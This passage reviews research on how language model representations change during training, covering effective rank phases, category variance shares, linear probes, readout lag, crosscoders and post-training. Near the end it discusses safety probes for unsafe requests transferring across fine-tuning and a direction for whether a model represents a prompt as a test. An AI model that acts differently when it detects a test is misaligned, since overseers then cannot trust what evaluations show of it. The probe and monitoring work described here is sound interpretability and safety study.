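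Training steps are a poor unit for comparing models because batch sizes differ. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia, but only about 0.2 billion in the models that Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained with smaller batches for *Logic Before Language*, which plots its measurements against tokens seen. Matching models by loss wouldn't solve the problem, because two of the paper's models reached the same loss with different geometry. The one trained first on formal logic had a more concentrated spectrum.

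Even at equal token counts, other training settings can affect geometry. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models and found that larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of the readout without reliably improving performance. They recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched training settings. The effective rank of the representations varied much less, so the readout's effective rank is not a substitute for it.

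Every checkpoint should process the same held-out texts, because training examples can cluster more tightly than new ones. The number of texts also limits the effective rank, which can't exceed 499 for 500 centred representations, however many dimensions the model uses. Li and colleagues needed about 10,000 samples. Because sample size affects effective rank, *NeuroLens* (2026), which measures it in brain recordings, uses the same number of trials from each day. Measuring several layers shows whether a change affects the whole network or only the last layer, where collapse is usually strongest.

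A trained model should be compared with its own untrained version, because baselines differ between models. Abrahao found that the between-category share of variance before training was about 3% in Pythia but 0.2% in OLMo-2. A share of 3% after training would therefore mean no change in Pythia but a fifteenfold increase in OLMo-2.

Researchers also have to check that the checkpoints differ. Abrahao's software was supposed to load eight checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, but it silently loaded the final model every time. He noticed because the measurements didn't change. For OLMo-2, he stored each checkpoint separately and computed a fingerprint of its weights, which confirmed that all 14 were distinct. He had extracted the other Pythia checkpoints before adding this safeguard, and checked only that their measurements changed over time. That test would catch eight identical files but could miss a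 single duplicate.

### Criteria fixed before the run

A researcher with four measurements, several layers and many checkpoints can almost always find a curve that rises or falls as expected. Fixing the criteria in advance leaves less room to pick such a curve afterwards. Before extracting any OLMo-2 checkpoint except the untrained one, Abrahao wrote four criteria into his analysis script, based on what he had seen in Pythia. Three concerned the timing and direction of changes in the variance shares. The fourth required the class-distance normalised variance of the categories to reach a minimum early and end at least 1.3 times higher.

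The first three criteria were met. The variance reached an early minimum and then rose, but only by a factor of 1.21, which was below the threshold, so Abrahao reported the fourth as a failure. Without the threshold, he could have counted that curve as a successful replication. The criteria tested only whether the pattern recurred in one other model and did not test his explanation of it.

The direction a measurement is expected to move also has to suit the kind of change in the model. When Wang fine-tuned a model repeatedly on the same eight examples, its loss on held-out text ended 75% higher than a normally fine-tuned model's, and its effective rank was nearly twice as high. A monitor that treated only a falling rank as a warning would have rated this model the healthiest.

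Wang then tested monitors for changes in either direction, using a protocol fixed in advance. He set the alarm thresholds on two healthy training runs and tested them on a third, rotating which run was held out. Testing them on the same two runs would have guaranteed no false alarms. The combined monitor gave a false alarm on the held-out run in all three rotations, because healthy runs differed more from one another than each varied within itself.

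## Do language model representations sharpen or flatten as training proceeds?

Language model representations do both, at different times and by different measures. As Pythia and OLMo-2 models pretrain, the variance of their representations concentrates in fewer dimensions, spreads over more, and then concentrates again. Broad categories of tokens are most distinct within the first thousand steps, then become less distinct, and in most cases partly recover. Linear probes for individual concepts mostly keep improving. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can concentrate the variance or spread it out, but probes fitted beforehand often still work.

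### Three phases in the spectrum

Li and colleagues ran web text through successive checkpoints and measured the last layer's representation of the final token in each passage. While the learning rate was ramping up, the effective rank fell sharply as the representations concentrated along a few dominant directions. Models at this stage produce repetitive text that ignores the context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold before shrinking again. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction each time.

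The pattern appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in the intermediate layers as well as the last, and on several text collections. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a similar fall, recovery and late fall in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further spreading and concentrating late in its training run of about 4 trillion tokens, so there may be more than three phases.

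Li and colleagues also examined what the models learned in each phase. They measured memorisation of short phrases by comparing the probabilities that Pythia and a lookup model gave to the answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For each token, the lookup model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text and counts the tokens that followed it. That run was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose while the variance was spreading, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose steeply at about the time the correlation levelled off, so most of the gain came while the variance was concentrating again.

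Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short-phrase statistics in the spreading phase and longer-range dependencies in the concentrating phase. The timing is consistent with this, but TriviaQA is an ambiguous test of long-range dependencies, since a model can also get a question wrong because it doesn't know the fact.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both phases. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank in all six models tested (−0.62 to −0.89). That can't mean a lower rank is better in general, since accuracy also improved while the rank was growing. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly found that the effective rank of the readout in their small models helps predict performance but doesn't determine it.

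Using only their ten highest-variance directions, all six models, including Pythia-1B, scored below the 25% expected from guessing on SciQ's four-option questions. Keeping the top 50 raised accuracy only to 31–33%. Removing the top ten or the top 50 from the full representation changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to measure the whole spectrum instead of a few leading directions.

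### Why would the variance concentrate twice?

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. They assumed that the inputs are orthogonal, so training can move each example's representation without affecting the others, as in the unconstrained features model. In their model, some classes are more common than others, and the representations have fewer dimensions than there are classes.

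In this model, the common classes separate first. The representations then expand, which makes the predictions for those classes more confident and raises the effective rank. When the rare classes start to separate, no dimensions are left for them, so training reuses the existing ones. Most of the new variance goes into the dominant direction, and the effective rank falls.

The last phase disappeared and the effective rank kept growing when the classes were equally common or there were enough dimensions. A simplex frame can form under the same conditions, and it uses its K − 1 dimensions equally. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the last phase.

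The accompanying theorem proves that each singular value of the representation matrix grows in proportion to its current size, multiplied by a factor that depends on the remaining errors. If that factor is the same for every direction, the effective rank doesn't change. For example, if singular values of 3 and 2 both double, the first direction has 69% of the variance before and after. Variance concentrates only if the factor is larger for the dominant direction. It was larger in the simulation, but this doesn't follow from proportional growth alone.

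### Categories stand out early

Abrahao measured the share of variance that lies between categories, using ten categories that he fixed from the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this share stayed at its initial value of about 3% through step 16, then rose severalfold between steps 32 and 64 at every model size with enough early checkpoints to measure this. It peaked at 15–21% between steps 64 and 512, when the model had seen at most about a billion tokens, less than 1% of its training text.

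The share then fell for thousands of steps, reaching a minimum of about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. The within-token share rose from a low of 66–68% to more than 83%. The clusters also became looser relative to the distances between them. Class-distance normalised variance rose from a low of 3.1–4.9, between steps 256 and 1,000, to 4.8–9.0 at the end of training. Even the lowest values are far from neural collapse, and the models moved further from it while their predictions improved.

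In four of the six Pythia sizes, the between-category share later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, it went from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at the end. In Pythia-6.9B, which had fewer checkpoints, it rose by only 12%. In Pythia-1B, the share instead declined overall after its peak and ended at 4.6%, and Abrahao doesn't know why. The final Pythia-1B model also has the largest within-token share of the 14 models he measured, at 91%.

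He then repeated the measurement on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which met three of the four criteria he had set in advance.

| Tokens seen by OLMo-2-1B | Between-category share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| About 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Grouping the tokens by part of speech instead of by clustering gave lower values but the same pattern, with a peak of 12.8%, a minimum of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the clustering algorithm.

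Abrahao notes that the minimum falls at a similar point in both families, at 21 billion tokens in OLMo-2 and 8–67 billion in Pythia. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OLMo-2 has no public checkpoint between about 1 billion and 21 billion tokens, so its true minimum could lie anywhere in that gap or shortly after it. The evidence for the early peak in OLMo-2 also comes from a single checkpoint.

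### Do the two accounts describe the same change?

The two sets of measurements cover several of the same models, but Abrahao leaves aligning them on the same checkpoints to future work, and there appears to be no published comparison. We can compare them roughly for Pythia because its learning rate stops rising at step 1,430.

| Stage of Pythia's training | Effective rank | Between-category share |
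|---|---|---|
| Learning rate rising (to step 1,430) | Falls sharply | Jumps, peaks by step 512, starts to fall |
| Middle | Grows two- to threefold | Falls to a minimum at steps 4,000–32,000 |
| Late (to step 143,000) | Shrinks | Partly recovers in four of six sizes |

In the table, the categories and the spectrum go through their stages in the same order. In the first stage, the categories sharpen as the spectrum becomes more concentrated, as expected, because the means of ten categories can span at most nine dimensions. In the middle stage, more of the variance comes from differences between contexts, which can fill many more dimensions. However, it is unknown whether the effective rank starts to shrink at the same step as the categories start to recover.

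Category structure also accounts for too little of the variance to explain the change in effective rank. Suppose that 20% of the variance is spread evenly over nine category dimensions and the other 80% evenly over 500 more. The effective rank is then 369. If the category share drops to 6% and nothing else changes, the effective rank rises to 493, an increase of only a third. For the effective rank to double or triple, the remaining variance must spread out as well. By the same calculation, the late recovery in the 160-million-parameter model would lower the effective rank by only about 8%.

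Li and colleagues found the late concentration of variance in Pythia-1B too, although its categories never recovered. Variance can therefore concentrate late in training without the broad categories becoming more distinct, which is another reason to treat the two accounts separately.

The measurements also differ in layer, text and token position. Li and colleagues used the last layer and the end of each web passage. Abrahao used the second-to-last layer, Wikipedia text, and only the positions before tokens that occurred at least 50 times. These choices could explain some of the apparent agreement or disagreement.

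### Partial recovery or dissolution?

In the transformers that Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained on artificial languages, category structure also developed early but kept fading as the representations approached a simplex frame. Abrahao argues that training does not lead real models to this state.

His final measurements support his claim about the endpoint. In Pythia-160M, the differences between ten categories account for 56% of the variance among token means. If the 559 tokens he measured were equally common and their means formed a simplex frame, any division into ten groups would account for 9/558, or 1.6%. The clustering algorithm inflates the 56% by selecting groups that are far apart, but it could not do so in an exact simplex frame, where all the means are the same distance from each other.

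This doesn't count against the artificial-language results under the conditions tested, which were repeated data and one correct answer per input. The two studies also measure different things. A between-category share can fall because representations of the same token in different contexts spread out, even if the category means don't move. In the artificial languages, the similarity between different labels itself decreased.

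The recovery may not be permanent either. In OLMo-2, the share fell from 12.4% to 10.8% between 1.3 and 4 trillion tokens, then to 10.4% during a final stage of training with a falling learning rate. Pythia's training stopped at about 300 billion tokens, so we can't tell whether its recovery would have reversed.

Abrahao explains the recovery by arguing that the model must still predict which category comes next, so category information stays useful. This fits the data, but he ran no intervention to test it, and by the same argument we would expect a recovery in Pythia-1B.

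### Individual concepts

A model can keep information about categories even as their share of the variance falls. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for 12 linguistic concepts, including part of speech, types of named entity and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. To discount memorised words, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on arbitrary labels. The resulting scores usually rose and then levelled off. Part of speech therefore remained readable during the long stretch in which the variance share of Abrahao's part-of-speech groups fell.

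The paper also measures how strongly the loss depends on each concept. At each checkpoint, the researchers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. They then find the fraction of the squared gradient that lies in the subspace used by the concept's probe, and compare it with the fraction expected for a random subspace of the same size:

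log₂ (observed fraction / (k/d))

Here k is the number of dimensions in the subspace and d is the number in the representation. In Pythia-410M, the part-of-speech subspace has 15 of 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would get about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the part-of-speech subspace got 6%, its score would be 2. The paper defines Concept Energy as this score minus the score for a probe with arbitrary labels.

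For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed above zero. The peak came around the time when Abrahao's categories stand out most. The loss is most sensitive to these concepts early in training, and later training depends relatively more on other directions. For some word-frequency concepts, Concept Energy rose again late in training. Almost half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak.

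Wang, Mallinar and colleagues emphasise that the first peak in Concept Energy usually comes before the probe's steepest improvement (for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger). But if they date Concept Energy by when half of its total has accumulated, it comes first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. Neighbouring checkpoints are also about a factor of two apart, which limits how precisely either event can be dated. The paper warns that Concept Energy measures sensitivity and doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

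### The readout lags behind

In the same study, a probe on Pythia-410M predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and it improved fastest around step 300. The model's own grammatical accuracy improved fastest around step 1,400. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Learning to Read Out* that such delays occur because the model is still learning the readout.

Tracking every readout row across 32 checkpoints showed that Pythia's readout reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600. Using the untrained rows of the 160-million-parameter model, a linear classifier could barely beat guessing at identifying WordNet categories such as animals. By step 1,000 it could recognise all 35 categories tested. OLMo-2-7B's readout also changed most early in training, but not by more than chance alignment of the measurements could explain.

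By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's last layer could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model still predicted "is" or "are" no better than chance. The model's preference between the two words depends only on the dot product of the representation with the difference between the readout rows for "is" and "are". If singular and plural subjects differ along a direction perpendicular to that difference, a probe can find the direction while the output stays at chance. Neural collapse predicts that readout rows align with class means, but here the representations encoded whether the subject was singular or plural before that alignment formed.

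Using the readout from a later checkpoint can improve an early checkpoint's predictions. When He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's representations from step 256 with its readout from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.50 nats. Using the final readout with the step-1,000 representations raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%. That gain depended on the final readout's orientation, since rotating it to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible cut accuracy to 57%.

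One experiment tested whether the readout's own learning speed matters by comparing 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a fourfold higher rate, the readout developed sooner, the gap between probe and output closed earlier, and the loss was 1.20 nats lower at 0.27 billion tokens. By the end of training, the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The experiment used only one run per setting. The readout also has about 42% of the parameters in a model this small, so the effect could be weaker in larger models.

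A sudden improvement in a model's output isn't good evidence that its representations have just changed, because they may have separated the relevant concept hundreds of steps earlier.

### From word fragments to grammar

Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once, can show which features a model gains and loses. A crosscoder learns one list of features and gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can follow a feature even if its direction changes. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of three models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. They estimated how much each feature contributed to correct subject–verb agreement.

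In Pythia, many of the useful features after 1 billion tokens responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, some responded to broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", became important only later. Accuracy had plateaued by 4 billion tokens, even though the features kept changing after that. OLMo's features shifted in a similar way over a longer period.

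These results are hard to compare with Abrahao's. He found that broad categories' share of variance peaks before about 1 billion tokens, while Bayazit and colleagues found abstract grammatical features gaining importance long after that. Both can be true, because a feature may become important for agreement without accounting for much variance. Labelling the features also involves human judgement, and a crosscoder, like any sparse autoencoder, can't test whether concepts are directions.

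### Has anyone tracked the parallelism score?

No published study appears to have tracked the parallelism score through a language model's pretraining. This is a significant gap because Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that the score can rise close to 1 and then fall, and their evidence comes from small image networks.

Bayazit and colleagues studied BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. For each language, they listed the ten features that mattered most for number agreement, then counted how many the languages shared. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared a moderate number after 6 billion tokens, slightly fewer after 55 billion, and considerably more after 341 billion. One feature responded to words for "boss" in five languages. Languages that use the same feature share a direction, so the later increase is indirect evidence that directions may have become more alike across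 languages late in training.

This evidence is only a hint, because the lists contain ten features each and come from three checkpoints. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those it did share responded to punctuation or parentheses. Two languages could also share a feature while most of the difference between singular and plural remained specific to each language.

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) compares a concept's steering vector at one checkpoint with its vector at another. A high cosine means that the direction has stopped moving. The parallelism score compares a concept's directions in two contexts at the same checkpoint, so the two measures can give different results. For example, gender could have stable but perpendicular directions in English and French, or a single shared direction that rotates throughout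 training. The paper also reports that the first principal component, which it uses to represent a concept, explains a growing share of the variance. We would expect this if examples of the concept were becoming more parallel, but this measure doesn't compare directions across contexts.

The linear maps that Merullo and colleagues found early in OLMo's training don't fill the gap either, since such maps don't require parallel directions.

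### What post-training does to the variance

Li and colleagues also followed a Llama-3.1-8B model through the three stages of the Tülu 3.1 post-training recipe. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

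They suggest that DPO spreads the variance because its loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train some image models. Those losses separate a correct match from incorrect ones, and earlier work found that they raise the effective rank. The curves come from one model and one recipe, so other recipes might give a different pattern.

To study robustness, Li and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from across pretraining and fine-tuned each on a set of conversations about being helpful and harmless. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on new conversations from the same set, but on a different set of instructions, the loss stopped improving or got slightly worse. Another language model then judged these models against copies fine-tuned on the second set. The win rate of the models fine-tuned on the conversations fell from 14% to 9% with more pretraining,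 which suggests that the choice of fine-tuning data had a larger effect on later checkpoints.

This experiment varied the length of pretraining, not how much fine-tuning spread the variance. It supports the claim that heavily pretrained models are more sensitive to their fine-tuning data, but not the stronger claim that a higher effective rank makes a model less robust. The robustness tests also didn't cover DPO.

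After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it did before this stage when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its chance of solving each is 28% with 16 attempts and 99% with 256. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 50% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the model will almost certainly solve the first with 16 attempts but can't solve the second even with 256. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of solutions it tries.

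Li and colleagues link this narrowing to the falling effective rank. The two happened together, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Training that rewards a few successful kinds of answer could cause both.

### Do old probes still work?

Evidence so far is encouraging for using a probe fitted to a pretrained model to rank inputs after post-training, but less encouraging for keeping the probe's original threshold.

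*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) fitted truth probes to the base version of Mistral-7B and found that they still worked on the instruction-tuned version. On statements about cities, they were 95.8% accurate, compared with 95.9% for probes fitted to the tuned model. On Spanish–English translations, the base model's probes were more accurate than the tuned model's (88.8% against 84.1%). The paper reached the same conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B. It left out another fine-tuned version of Mistral that performed no better than guessing on these datasets, so the results don't cover every kind of fine-tuning.

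Probes trained on a base model still work after fine-tuning has rotated the directions in its representations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognise unsafe requests, then applied them to instruction-tuned versions and to versions fine-tuned on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the chance that the probe ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, which was 88–93% in the base models, changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points.

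This is partly because a rotation of this size removes little of the separation between the two groups. If the groups form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 82% at 35 degrees. In the versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that new probes achieved, somewhat more than expected from the angles. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' output. The prompts were also slightly easier to separate in the new models, which made up for some of the loss.

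Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one representing whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under the same training. So the rotation seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning on new text rather than one specific to safety.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures a direction for whether an OLMo model represents a prompt as a test. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with those of the post-trained models at 7 billion parameters, and 0.83 at 32 billion. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in the final reasoning model were nearly identical to one another, with cosines of at least 0.998. Almost all the rotation during post-training had therefore happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

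Reinforcement learning on its own may move representations even less. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning and found cosines of 0.9998 or more between their representations of the same prompt. He left these versions out of the main study because they had changed too little to test a probe. This result is compatible with the fall in effective rank that Li and colleagues measured, because they used a different model and because a few very large coordinates can keep a cosine near 1 while smaller ones change.

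A probe can rank prompts the same way after fine-tuning and still classify them differently, because fine-tuning may shift all the scores up or down. Tsatsos tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, using each probe's default threshold. The probes flagged 29–42% of these prompts as unsafe in the base models. The same probes and thresholds flagged 38–68% in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text.
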